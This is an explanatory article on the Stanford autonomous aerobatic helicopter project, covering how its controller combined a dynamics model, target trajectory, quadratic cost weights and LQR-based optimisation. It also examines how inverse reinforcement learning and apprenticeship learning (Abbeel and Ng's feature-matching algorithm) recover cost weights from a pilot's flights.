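# Inverse reinforcement learning and the cost weights of the Stanford aerobatic helicopter

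## What did the Stanford helicopter do, and what was its controller made of?

Stanford University's autonomous helicopter research project taught radio-controlled model helicopters to fly aerobatics without a human pilot. Andrew Ng, a professor of computer science, directed it. Pieter Abbeel and Adam Coates, then his graduate students, were lead authors on most of its papers, and a succession of expert hobby pilots flew the demonstrations. Its main results run from an upside-down hover at the end of 2003 to a 2010 journal paper that describes two complete airshows.

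Writers on artificial intelligence often cite the project as a success of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, a number that measures how well the machine is doing, and an algorithm finds behaviour that maximises it. IRL instead infers a reward that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour. How well the helicopter fits that description depends on what its controller consisted of and which parts came from the pilot.

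### The aircraft and its flights

Helicopters are unstable, meaning that small errors grow unless something corrects them. In *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), a press release, Abbeel compares flying one to balancing a long pole in the palm of the hand. Because of this instability, a controller can't just record an expert's stick movements and play them back. The first gust would push the aircraft off course, and the recorded movements would not correct for it.

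Abbeel, Coates and colleagues flew the 2006 manoeuvres with an XCell Tempest, a competition-class aerobatic model with a two-stroke engine, about 135 cm long and weighing about five kilograms. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* describes this work. The team later added the Synergy N9, a model of similar size. Both came as off-the-shelf kits. An orientation sensor on board measured rotation and acceleration. Satellite positioning worked only while the antenna pointed at the sky, so for most of the aerobatics the team tracked the helicopter with cameras on the ground. A ground computer combined these readings to estimate the helicopter's position and motion, then worked out the next command and sent it up by radio, 10 times a second in 2006 and 20 times a second later. In the later set-up, the commands went out through a hobby transmitter held by a safety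 pilot, and only while the pilot held down a switch. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, the 2010 journal paper by Abbeel, Coates and Ng, describes this set-up in detail.

Autonomous helicopters could already hover, land and fly close to level when the project began. Kim, Jordan and colleagues, including Ng, had fitted a model of a helicopter to data and used it to learn hovering and several manoeuvres from a radio-control competition (*Autonomous Helicopter Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, 2003). Less had been done in aerobatics, though another group had flown a stall-turn, a split-S and a roll in forward flight. All but the last of the dates below come from the flight videos on Stanford's project page.

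- December 2003: sustained hover upside down (the paper appeared in 2004).
- November 2006: repeated flips and rolls, and two kinds of funnel.
- June 2007: flips and rolls that follow a single demonstration by the pilot.
- September 2007: flips and the "tic-toc", from several demonstrations.
- November 2007: the first airshow, and "chaos".
- May 2008: autorotation, an emergency landing with the engine off.
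- June 2008: a second airshow, with a different programme.
- June 2010: the journal paper that draws the work together.

In a flip, the helicopter turns a forward somersault on the spot. A quarter of the way round, its nose points straight down and the rotor pushes sideways, so nothing holds the aircraft up and it drops. At the halfway point it is upside down, and the controller tilts the main rotor blades the other way (negative collective) so that the rotor pushes upwards again and the helicopter regains the lost height as it keeps rotating. A roll is the same movement around the nose-to-tail axis. The 2006 controllers flew flips and rolls back to back, which is harder than flying one because there is no pause to hover and correct errors in between.

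A funnel is a fast circle flown sideways with the tail (or, in the other version, the nose) always pointing at the centre. To stay in the circle the helicopter has to lean, so that part of the rotor's thrust holds it up and part pulls it inwards. The tangent of the lean angle is *v*²/(*rg*), where *v* is the speed, *r* the radius and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 5.3 metres a second around a circle of 5 metres' radius, the angle is about 30 degrees. The manoeuvre gets its name because the tilted helicopter's body sweeps out the surface of an upside-down cone. A good funnel passes through the same points on every lap, and the team flew twelve laps.

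The later manoeuvres were harder. In a tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail towards the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. In the chaos manoeuvre, it flips in place while spinning about its own vertical axis, typically at more than 300 degrees a second. The airshows combined about a dozen such manoeuvres in rapid sequence, including loops, stall-turns and a fast backward funnel, so the controller also had to handle the transitions between them.

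### Four ingredients

The controller combined a dynamics model, a target trajectory and a cost function, and an optimiser turned these into feedback commands.

The dynamics model is a set of equations that predict how the helicopter will accelerate, given its current motion and the positions of the four controls. (Two of these tilt the aircraft, one sets the main rotor's thrust and one turns the tail.) The team wrote the form of the equations by hand, from physics and from tests of which terms improved a simulator's predictions over two seconds. The coefficients came from flight data. In 2006 the equation for rolling was

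change in roll rate = B × (roll rate) + C × (sideways control) + D + noise

and a standard regression supplied B, C and D. The data for the flips and rolls amounted to five minutes of flying, in which the pilot swept each control back and forth at different speeds. All of it was upright, because the sensors worked much worse upside down. That model was good enough to flip with. The funnels needed more: the initial controllers flew them poorly, and the team went round twice more, refitting the model on what had just happened in the air.

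A single set of equations was not accurate enough for the airshows, because its predictions of vertical acceleration could be wrong by up to three times the acceleration due to gravity. Abbeel and colleagues therefore kept the equations, fitted to 20 minutes of flight, as a baseline and learned corrections for each moment of the routine from the pilot's demonstrations.

The target trajectory lists the position, orientation and speed that the helicopter should have at each instant. In 2006 engineers wrote it by hand, but hand-written paths are usually impossible to fly. For example, no helicopter can flip while staying perfectly in place. From 2007 the trajectory came from the pilot's demonstrations. Even an expert's flips drift and wobble, but differently each time, so *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) treats every demonstration as a noisy copy,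 stretched or squeezed in time, of one hidden trajectory that the pilot meant to fly. The method alternates between lining up the demonstrations in time and estimating the hidden trajectory that best agrees with them and with the dynamics model. Simply averaging the demonstrations would not work, because the average of several flyable paths may not be flyable, and the pilot reaches the same point of a manoeuvre at different moments on different attempts.

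In the 2010 account, the pilot flew a manoeuvre about ten times and the team kept roughly the best five. The engineers also added some knowledge to the learned trajectory by hand, for example that flips should stay in one place and that loops should lie in a vertical plane. The trajectory did not have to copy a demonstration of the same manoeuvre. For chaos, the pilot demonstrated only in-place flips, and the group modified the controller to add the spin.

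The cost function adds up squared errors and squared control effort over the flight, each multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts. The helicopter papers call its negative the reward. Engineers chose the quadratic form and the list of things to penalise, 24 of them in 2006, and IRL was used only in setting the weights. In 2006, Abbeel and colleagues ran an IRL algorithm on a recorded pilot's flight, found that the intermediate weights it generated were often unsafe to fly, and chose the weights by hand, using the pilot's flying as the standard.

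The optimiser is the only ingredient that is entirely computational. It is based on the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method that finds the exact best feedback controller when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. A helicopter's dynamics are highly nonlinear, so the optimiser approximates them with linear dynamics near the current flight path, solves that easier problem, simulates the resulting controller to get a new path, and repeats the process from there. The group called this differential dynamic programming (DDP) in 2006. In 2010 they noted that DDP strictly includes a further term, and that their method is more accurately called Gauss-Newton LQR.

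For flips with hand-written target trajectories, the procedure at first failed to converge because the targets were too far from anything the helicopter could fly. The researchers fixed this by starting with a fictitious model in which the helicopter moved to its target almost automatically, then gradually blending in the real dynamics. Later controllers also re-ran the optimiser at every control step during flight, looking two seconds ahead.

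The output is a list of gains, one set for each time step, that convert the current error into a correction on the controls. If a gust pushes the helicopter half a metre out of its circle during a funnel, the ground computer finds the error by comparing the estimated position with the target trajectory, and the gains turn it into a small tilt back towards the path. The size of the tilt depends on the model, which predicts how strongly the aircraft will respond, and on the weights, which set how much half a metre matters against the effort and abruptness of correcting it. A mistake in any of the inputs shows up in the same way, as a bad command, which is partly why it is hard to tell from a successful flight how much each input contributed.

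| Ingredient | Flips, rolls and funnels (2006) | Airshows (2007–2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Form by hand; coefficients from the pilot's flights, plus the computer's own flights for the funnels | The same baseline approach, plus corrections for each moment, learned from demonstrations and later autonomous flights |
| Target trajectory | By hand | Learned from the pilot's demonstrations, with some hints by hand |
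| Cost function | Form by hand; weights by hand, guided by comparison with the pilot | Form by hand; a fairly wide range of settings worked |
| Optimiser | Computed before the flight | Computed before the flight and again during it |

### Three things under one name

The group used "apprenticeship learning" for any method that takes advantage of an expert's demonstrations. On the helicopter the phrase covered three different jobs.

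One was learning the dynamics model. Algorithms that learn a model typically explore by trying actions whose effects they cannot yet predict, which on a helicopter means a crash. In 2005, Abbeel and Ng proposed fitting a model to the pilot's data, flying the best controller that model allows, and refitting the model if the flight goes badly. They proved that under certain assumptions this procedure reaches expert performance in a polynomial number of rounds. In practice, the 2006 work never needed more than three. The procedure uses the pilot's data to learn the helicopter's physics, not to infer what the pilot wants.

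The 2008 contribution was learning the target trajectory. This does involve a guess about the pilot's intentions, since the algorithm estimates the flight the pilot was attempting rather than the flights actually flown. But its output is a path through the air for one particular routine.

IRL in the strict sense means learning the reward. Ng and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had published on IRL in 2000, and the helicopter group used an algorithm from a 2004 paper by Abbeel and Ng. The algorithm looks for reward weights under which an optimal controller would fly as the expert does. Unlike a recorded path, these weights could in principle carry over to a manoeuvre that the pilot never flew.

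The papers make it easy to confuse learning a trajectory with learning a reward function. The conclusion of the 2006 paper credits apprenticeship learning with determining the reward function, although the paper describes the researchers choosing the weights by hand. The 2010 paper has a section called "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations", which describes how a trajectory is inferred. That heading is partly justified, because the cost penalises distance from the target, so learning the target means learning part of the cost. But in the same paper Abbeel and colleagues distinguish their method from IRL, which, they write, extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory". A reader who sees only the headline claim that the helicopter learned its reward from an expert could easily mistake the success of the trajectory method for a success of IRL.

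The difference matters because people want to use the helicopter as evidence for value learning, the proposal that AI systems infer human goals from human behaviour or judgements, so that nobody has to write the goals down. The helicopter looks like a small working example. According to *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly*, the researchers found it hard even to define "flying well", and settled on whatever an expert pilot does at an airshow. But IRL was only ever meant to supply the controller's cost weights, so the strength of the helicopter as evidence that machines can learn human values depends on how much those weights contributed to the flying.

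## What do the weights in a quadratic cost do, and why are they hard to choose?

An engineer supplies two dozen cost weights, and LQR turns them into feedback gains. The weights are hard to choose because the engineer can't tell from the numbers how the aircraft will fly.

### The cost and its 24 features

Write e(t) for the error at time step t, meaning the gap between the helicopter's actual state and the state that the target trajectory lists for that moment. Write u(t) for the four control inputs. The cost of a flight is the sum, over all time steps, of

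e(t)ᵀ Q e(t) + u(t)ᵀ R u(t)

Q and R are matrices, square tables of weights. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a single number. If Q has entries only on its diagonal, the first product is q₁e₁² + q₂e₂² + …, with one weight for each kind of error. An entry off the diagonal would penalise two errors occurring together, such as being too low while sinking. Because the errors are squared, an error of two metres adds four times as much to the cost as an error of one. Murray (2006), in the Caltech lecture *LQR Control*, also requires R to put a positive cost on every control input. If an input had no cost, nothing in the cost function would limit how hard the controller used it.

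The 24 features that Abbeel and colleagues used in 2006 are all squares, and they fall into four groups:

- errors in the state: three numbers each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation
- the four control inputs
- the change in each control input from one time step to the next
- integrated errors, which are running totals of past error

The first three groups come to twelve, four and four. That leaves four for the integrated errors, though the paper gives only the total.

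The cost includes integrated errors to handle steady disturbances. A controller that responds only to the present error makes no correction when that error is zero, so in a constant crosswind the helicopter settles slightly off target. A running total of the error grows for as long as the offset lasts, and the correction grows with it. The 2006 controllers shrank the total by 1% at each step, so an error from ten seconds ago still counted for about a third of its original size.

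The team learned early from the integral terms that raising a weight can make a controller worse. Integrating the orientation error made the funnels much better, but integrating the position error brought no benefit, and when the team raised the weight on that term, the controllers often became unstable. In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues suggested that this happened because a helicopter can push only along the axis of its rotor, so it cannot directly correct most position errors.

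### From weights to gains, working backwards

LQR needs linear dynamics, which for the error means

e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t) + noise

A describes how errors carry over from one step to the next, and B describes how the commands change those errors. Both can vary during the flight.

The method starts at the end of the flight. At the last time step there is nothing left to decide, so the remaining cost is eᵀQe. One step earlier, the controller has to choose a command that balances its own cost against the cost of the error it will leave behind. Both are quadratic in the command, so the best choice comes from ordinary calculus, and it turns out to be a fixed matrix times the current error. The cost from that step onwards is then again a quadratic, eᵀPe, with a new matrix P that sums up everything still to come (the "cost-to-go"). The same calculation therefore works one step earlier still, and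 so on back to take-off. Each round has two lines:

K(t) = (R + BᵀP(t+1)B)⁻¹ BᵀP(t+1)A

P(t) = Q + AᵀP(t+1)(A − BK(t))

The command in flight is u(t) = −K(t)e(t). Heavier weights in Q make P larger, which raises the gains in K. K depends on the inverse of R, so heavier weights in R lower the gains. Noise raises the average cost of a flight but does not change K.

Every gain depends on every weight. With twelve state errors and four controls, the gain matrix K has at least 48 entries at each time step. The funnel that the team reported in 2006 lasted 80 seconds at ten commands a second, so 24 weights affected more than 38,000 gains.

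A real helicopter's A and B depend on what it is doing, so DDP repeats this backward calculation around each newly simulated flight path, with new matrices for each moment. The first round uses the target trajectory in place of a simulated path. Because the cost is already quadratic, the only approximation is the linear model of the dynamics. That model is accurate only near the path, so the weights on orientation both express a preference for tidy flying and help keep the helicopter where the model is accurate. When the helicopter points the wrong way, the model is less accurate, which makes the commands less suitable and increases the orientation error. Without a cost on the integral of heading error, the funnels drifted 20 to 40 degrees off their heading, and the controllers often failed entirely.

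### One variable and one ratio

A system with one error and one control shows what a weight does to a gain. Let the error be x, let a command shift it directly, and let the cost add up over a long flight:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with cost q x² + r u² at each step

Both A and B are 1 here, so the backward calculation reduces to k = P/(r + P) for the gain and P(t) = q + P(t+1)(1 − k) for the cost-to-go. With q and r both equal to 1, the gain for the last decision is 0.5. One step earlier it is 0.6, then 0.615, then 0.618, where it settles. Away from the end of the flight the controller therefore removes about 62% of the error at every step. Setting P(t) equal to P(t+1) gives the settled gain for any weights:

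k² / (1 − k) = q/r

Only the ratios between the weights matter. Multiplying q and r by a thousand multiplies the cost of every flight by a thousand, which leaves the ranking of the flights unchanged. The helicopter's 24 weights therefore amount to 23 independent choices.

For ratios of 0.1, 1 and 10, the gains are about 0.27, 0.62 and 0.92, so a hundredfold change in the ratio multiplies the gain by about 3.4. Another hundredfold increase, from 10 to 1,000, raises it only from 0.92 to 0.999, because the best gain never exceeds 1, which removes all of the error in one step. This system drifts if left alone but does not run away, so a high enough r brings the gain down towards zero. The gain for an unstable system can't fall that far. Johansson, in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, a course at Sweden's KTH, works through an example whose error grows at a rate *a* when uncorrected. The least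 effort that will stabilise it is a command of −2|*a*|x, so the gain can't fall below 2|*a*|, however large r is.

So the weights for this small system don't have to be exact. An engineer who gets their ratio wrong by a factor of three still ends up with a sensible controller, provided that the model is right.

### The same weights on a slower machine

Suppose now that the real machine carries out each command one step late, and that the model leaves this out. The gains stay the same, since LQR computed them from the model, but the error now follows

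x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−1)

The solutions behave like powers of the roots of z² − z + k = 0. When k is above a quarter, the roots are a complex pair, so the error swings from side to side. The roots have magnitude √k, so at each step the swings shrink to √k times their previous size. The table compares the model with the machine for a starting error of 1.

| Ratio q/r | Gain k | Total squared error in the model | Total squared error on the delayed machine | Factor per step on the delayed machine |
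|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 0.96 |

The highest gain tracks best in the model, where it removes 92% of the error in a single step, but it is by far the worst on the machine. The first correction arrives late, so the controller issues a second one for an error that is already being corrected, and the system overshoots to −0.83 and then −0.91 before reversing. The swings take about 16 steps to halve, compared with three for the middle gain. With two steps of delay instead of one, the middle gain would make the system oscillate forever, and the highest would make the error grow without limit.

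LQR found the exact optimum for the system it was given, but anyone who chose among the three ratios by watching simulations would pick the worst one. The engineer could put the delay into the model, and the Stanford simulator did include several such imperfections: noise in the measurements, the software that estimates the state, and a filter that removes vibration from the rotor blades (which spin 25 times a second) but adds some delay. When the team varied these in simulation, the filter's delay and the noise in the state estimates hurt performance most, while random disturbances to the helicopter's motion hardly mattered. A simulator can only include the flaws its builders know about, though, and in 2006 the first flip controller worked in simulation but oscillated in the air.

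Optimisation can make the gap worse, because a controller tuned hard to a model may exploit the model's mistakes. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, cite several earlier results of this kind and report an experiment in which a simulated helicopter has to hover under a quadratic cost. They fitted a model to flight data and computed one controller by repeating the linearise-and-solve loop until it converged, and another by running the backward calculation once, around the desired hover. With the same amount of data, the single pass gave the better controller and took much less computation. The experiment shows that optimising more thoroughly in a model can produce a controller that flies worse outside it. It isn't direct evidence about how a controller exploits a faulty model in the air, because the "real" helicopter was also a simulation and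 Vemula and colleagues explain the result by a tighter bound on the controller's error.

### Penalising abrupt commands

To fix this, the 2006 team penalized changes in input, one of the groups of features listed above. Without this penalty, the controllers were unstable on the real helicopter and tended to switch rapidly between low and high commands.

The small example shows the effect. Take the troublesome ratio of 10, with q = 10 and r = 1, and add a cost of 10 times the squared change in command. LQR now returns a rule with some memory:

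u(t) = −0.47 x(t) + 0.22 u(t−1)

The controller responds about half as strongly to the error and carries over part of its previous command. On the delayed machine, the swings now shrink to 0.84 of their size at each step instead of 0.96, so they halve in about four steps instead of 16. The penalty helps even though the model still contains no delay, because it discourages the fast corrections that a late response turns into overshoot.

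A larger r would calm this system just as well, since a ratio of 1 already gives 0.79. The two penalties differ when a machine has to hold a constant command. A helicopter leaning into a funnel needs steady extra thrust for the whole circle. The r penalty adds cost throughout, while a penalty on changes adds nothing once the command is steady.

Flips and rolls raised the opposite problem, because they need some fast changes in the controls. The team therefore split the design into two phases. In the first, DDP planned the sequence of commands that would be best without noise. In the second, it designed the feedback controller with the inputs redefined as departures from that plan, so that the cost penalized only unplanned changes. The same weight now multiplied a different quantity, which is why a list of weights is hard to interpret without the definitions that go with it.

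### How engineers set weights, and why 24 are awkward

Engineers usually start with Bryson's rule, named after the Stanford engineer Arthur Bryson. They decide the largest acceptable value of each quantity and set its weight to one divided by the square of that value, so that each term in the cost equals 1 when its quantity reaches the limit. Suppose a helicopter may stray by 1 metre, point 10 degrees (0.17 radians) off target and use half the travel of a control stick. The weights are then 1 for position, about 33 for orientation and 4 for the stick. The orientation weight is large mostly because angles are measured in radians, not because orientation matters 33 times as much as position. The rule is useful mainly because it removes the effect of units from the comparison.

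*Linear Systems Part IV*, Hespanha's textbook chapter on LQR, presents the rule as a simple choice. The controller can still exceed any of the rule's limits, because a quadratic cost allows this whenever it reduces the rest of the cost enough. An open textbook from Middle Tennessee State University advises students to begin with the diagonal entries of Q and R and to add off-diagonal entries only if necessary.

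The engineer then adjusts the weights by trial and error. Wolfram, the maker of Mathematica, tells users of its LQR software that they will reach a good design iteratively. In a worked example from Automatic Control LTH's *FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019), a course at Lund University in Sweden, the third attempt uses a weight of 1 on the squared output, 0.1 on its squared speed and 100 on the squared input. This improves the damping but makes the control signal more aggressive. Typically, the engineer sees a fault, changes the weight that seems responsible, and finds that the change has affected something else.

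With one or two ratios, an engineer can choose the weights by eye. Bryson's *Some Connections Between Modern and Classical Control Concepts* promoted a graphical method that shows how a system's characteristic responses shift as the weighting changes. Each plot follows only one ratio, and the helicopter's cost had 23. Trying just three settings of each would mean testing about 94 billion combinations.

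Bryson's rule is also least useful for the unfamiliar features in the helicopter's cost. A pilot can say how many metres off course is too many, but hardly anyone has a feel for the largest acceptable change in tail-rotor command within a tenth of a second, or for the largest acceptable running total of heading error when that total is reduced by 1% ten times a second.

The weights also interact, but not in a stable pattern. In 2010 Abbeel and colleagues examined the cost-to-go matrix P for one of their later controllers. Each of its 17 eigenvalues measures how costly a particular combination of errors is, and at most moments in the flight, six of them made up 97% of the total. But the group could not find any combination that dominated consistently, so they had no short list of weights to concentrate on.

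Trials are also hard to score. Simulations are easy to run but can rank controllers in the wrong order, as the delay example shows. Flight tests are reliable, but a bad set of weights can crash the aircraft. Software that searches for weights automatically also needs a score, and the cost function can't supply it. Each set of weights defines its own cost, and the controller that LQR returns is always the best possible by that measure, so you can't tell which helicopter flew better by comparing a total of 50 under one set with a total of 80 under another. The Technion in Israel teaches its control students that no cost function can reflect all of their requirements, and that every controller is optimal for some cost function, although not every optimal controller makes sense.

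The standard has to come from outside the cost. The Stanford team had an expert pilot, and recordings of the pilot's flight and the computer's flight contain values for the same features.

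## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover weights from a pilot's flight?

IRL reverses hand tuning by starting from recorded flying and finding weights that would have produced it. Control engineers studied this inverse problem for LQR decades before machine learning researchers took it up, and the LQR case is the easiest one for seeing how much we can learn about the weights from a recording.

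### Working back from a gain

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of finding every cost function for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it completely for the case where the system, the control law and the quadratic cost stay constant over time, the controller can measure every state variable, and there is only one control.

The one-variable system from the previous section, where k²/(1 − k) = q/r, fits these conditions, so the one ratio that matters, q/r, can be calculated from k, the fraction of the error the pilot removes at each step. If a recording shows a pilot removing 27% of the error at every step, q/r is 0.27²/0.73, or about 0.1.

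The calculation becomes less reliable as the gain rises. A gain of 0.90 implies a ratio of 8 and a gain of 0.95 a ratio of 18, so a small error in measuring the pilot's stick movements can more than double the ratio. A pilot who overcorrects, with a gain of 1.05, gives a ratio of −22, which isn't a usable cost.

The recovered ratio also depends on the dynamics model. If each command really moves the machine only half as far as the model predicts, the correct formula is k²/(1 − k/2) = q/r, and a pilot with a gain of 0.92 has a ratio of about 1.6. An engineer who trusts the model would calculate 10.6.

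Even with two state variables, a pilot can fly well in a way that LQR would not produce. Suppose the command sets the helicopter's acceleration, the pilot responds to position error with gain *b* and to speed error with gain *c*, and the weight on the command is 1. In continuous time, the LQR equations then give a position weight of *b*² and a speed weight of *c*² − 2*b*. Gains of *b* = 1 and *c* = 2 give weights of 1 and 2, but gains of *b* = 1 and *c* = 1 give a speed weight of −1. A pilot with the second set of gains still brings the helicopter back to its target, after overshooting by about 16%, but no cost with non-negative weights would produce that flying.

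One solution is to let the cost include a term that multiplies the state by the control. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear feedback law is then optimal for some quadratic cost. The slightly bouncy pilot therefore has a cost function, but so does every other pilot with a linear feedback law, including bad pilots.

*Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) describes earlier methods that assumed the engineer knew the gains exactly and searched for matrices Q and R that fit them. For the helicopter, the gains have to be estimated from a recording of the flight. They change from step to step over a finite flight, so a longer flight has more of them to estimate. A recording as long as the 2006 funnel contains only 3,200 stick positions from which to estimate more than 38,000 gains.

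### Matching totals instead of gains

The helicopter group's algorithm doesn't estimate gains. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) had in mind tasks like driving on a motorway, where a competent driver trades off speed, safe distances and lane changes but could not write down the weights. They explained that copying a demonstrated path, as an earlier robot-arm project had done by penalising squared distance from it, would be useless for driving because traffic is different every time.

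They assumed that the expert is trying, not necessarily with success, to maximise a reward of the form

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The φ's are known, measurable features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The w's are unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A penalty is a negative weight, so the helicopter's cost weights are these w's with the sign reversed.

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected total reward of any controller is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. These are the expected totals of each feature over a run, with later steps counting slightly less (each step by a factor γ, a number just below 1). Two controllers with the same feature expectations get the same score whatever the weights are. The algorithm therefore looks for a controller whose totals match the expert's:

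1. Average the expert's recorded runs to estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E.
2. Pick any starting controller and compute its feature expectations in simulation.
3. Find the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every controller found so far by the widest margin.
4. Stop if that margin is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε.
5. Otherwise compute the optimal controller for those weights, simulate it, add it to the list and go back to step 3.

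Only step 3 is inverse reinforcement learning. In a space with one axis for each feature, the expert and each controller are points. The max-margin version finds the flat boundary that separates the expert's point from all the controllers' points by the widest gap, and the weight vector is perpendicular to that boundary. Support vector machines, a standard tool for sorting data into two classes, solve the same problem.

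The projection version is simpler. It keeps a running point, which starts at the first controller's point. Each round, it draws a line from the running point to the newest controller's point and moves the running point to the place on that line nearest the expert's point. The new weight vector is the expert's point minus the running point.

Each round requires fully solving the control problem and then running simulations to measure the result. According to Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, this is why learning a reward this way takes much more computation than finding a controller for a known reward.

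The algorithm returns a list of controllers. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer test them and choose an acceptable one. With k features, the designer needs to look at no more than k + 1 controllers, which is 25 for the helicopter's 24 features. Alternatively, software can pick one of the controllers at random at the start of each run, with the odds set so that the average feature totals come as close as possible to the expert's.

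### What the theorems guarantee

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most

n = O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. They also proved how much demonstration is enough. If the expert supplies at least

m = 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm stops within that number of rounds, and its output earns at least the expert's expected total reward minus ε. This holds for the true reward, whatever its weights are, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If the features capture the reward only approximately, the shortfall grows in proportion to the error.

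If the totals match to within ε, the two scores differ by at most ε. Their difference is w · (μ − μ_E), which can't exceed the length of w times the distance between μ and μ_E. The length is at most 1 and the distance at most ε.

With 24 features, a discount factor γ of 0.99, a 95% probability, and a tolerance of 5% of the largest possible total reward, the formula for m gives a worst case of about 132,000 demonstrations, and the inequality in the proof allows almost 90,000 rounds. The researchers' own experiments needed far fewer of both, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing that the method can't run forever or require exponentially many flights.

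Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers performance, and they say explicitly that the algorithm need not recover the expert's reward. In the projection version, the weights at any round are the remaining difference between the expert and the running point. When the two almost coincide, the weights point in whatever direction that small difference happens to have.

A controller can also match a pilot's averages without flying like the pilot. A mixed controller with a mean squared position error of 1 on half its flights and 7 on the other half has the same average error as a pilot whose error is always 4, so the theory scores them equally. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that an apprentice guaranteed to do almost as well as the expert by matching averages will also do almost as badly.

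### Gridworlds and a driving simulator

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in two simulations. One was a board of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried a reward. The features recorded which block the agent was in. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. Averaged over 40 boards, the two versions approached the expert's performance at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly ahead.

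They then varied the number of demonstrations. Their algorithm came close to the expert's score after a handful of recorded runs, far fewer than were needed by a program that copied the expert's action in each square the expert had visited. Two simpler imitation programs, which learned one pattern of moves per block, never reached the expert's level. Telling the algorithm which blocks carried rewards, but not how large the rewards were, further reduced the number of demonstrations it needed.

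The board met every assumption in the theorem. The reward was a weighted sum of the features, the expert was optimal, and the algorithm had the exact dynamics and an exact solver.

In the other simulation, a car drove on a three-lane motorway faster than the other traffic, and the controller could change lanes or drive on either verge. Fifteen features described the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers picked a controller by inspection. They judged that it reproduced the style in all five cases, though they had no true reward to score it against.

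The published weights only partly reflect the drivers' preferences. The collision weight was −0.077 for the "nice" driver and +0.234 for the "nasty" driver. For a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone else, the collision weight was close to zero (0.009) and the middle-lane weight was 0.81.

The method recovered finer preferences less accurately. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but the two weights were almost identical, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The driver was also supposed to dislike both verges more than anything except collisions. The left verge got a weight of −0.044 but the right verge got only −0.0035, probably because the driver spent about 7% of the demonstration on the right verge and none on the left. The resulting controller still drove much like the demonstrator, and both spent 60% of their time in the right lane.

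### A negative weight on position error

Some of the assumptions that made those simulations easy don't hold for a quadratic cost on a helicopter. For example, the lane features were always between 0 and 1, while a squared position error has no upper limit. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the problem. Abbeel and colleagues don't say why the algorithm's intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly, and this example shows only one possible reason.

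Use two features, the mean squared position error and the mean squared change in input. The pilot's flight scores (4, 1), which means drifting a bit but moving the sticks smoothly. The first controller scores (1, 9), so it stays closer to the path by jerking the controls around. In the first round both versions of the algorithm take the difference between the two points:

w = (4, 1) − (1, 9) = (3, −8)

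The max-margin version also shrinks this vector to length 1, which doesn't change its direction. The −8 is reasonable because it penalises abrupt commands. But the 3 rewards position error, because the pilot drifted more than the controller and the algorithm can't yet distinguish tolerating drift from wanting it.

Written as costs, these weights are −3 on squared position error and 8 on squared change in input. LQR can't use them, because Q must be positive semidefinite, which for a diagonal matrix means no negative entries. In the one-variable system, a controller that gives one push and then holds the command steady is penalised for changing the input only once, while the error and the reward for it keep growing. Within two steps the reward exceeds the penalty. Doubling the push quadruples the net reward, so the optimisation has no solution.

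The algorithm can recover from this in a simulator that limits how far the aircraft can go. Suppose the runaway controller ends up at (50, 0). The projection step then moves the running point to about (5.3, 8.2), and the new weight vector is (−1.3, −7.2). Both signs are now right, and cost weights of 1.3 and 7.2 give a usable trade-off. But the algorithm found them by simulating a helicopter that flew away, and the designer has to know not to try the weights that made it do so on the real one.

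A flawed simulator can produce the same wrong sign even when the pilot is perfect. Suppose the pilot of the delayed machine from the previous section cares equally about error and effort (q = r = 1) and allows for the delay exactly. Starting from an error of 1, the pilot accumulates a total squared error of 2.17 and a total squared effort of 0.45. In the model, which has no delay, the optimal controller for the same weights scores 1.17 and 0.45. The difference is (1, 0), a reward for error alone. Even an engineer who started from the pilot's true weights would therefore move away from them after one round, because the delay caused the pilot's extra error and the algorithm can account for it only as a preference.

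Syed and Schapire prevent the sign problem by requiring nonnegative weights, so the engineer has to state in advance which features are good and which are bad. This knowledge also lets their controller outperform the expert when it can improve on every feature at once, and the number of rounds grows with log k rather than k log k. The constraint helps only if the engineer knows the signs. An engineer who doesn't could list every feature twice, once with each sign, but that brings back the original problem.

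Even with the correct signs, the intermediate weights can be unsafe. If the max-margin step in the example can only penalise, its best solution puts all the weight on abrupt commands and none on position. That is a valid LQR cost, but the controller that minimises it never moves the sticks, so an unstable helicopter would crash.

### What perfect data cannot settle

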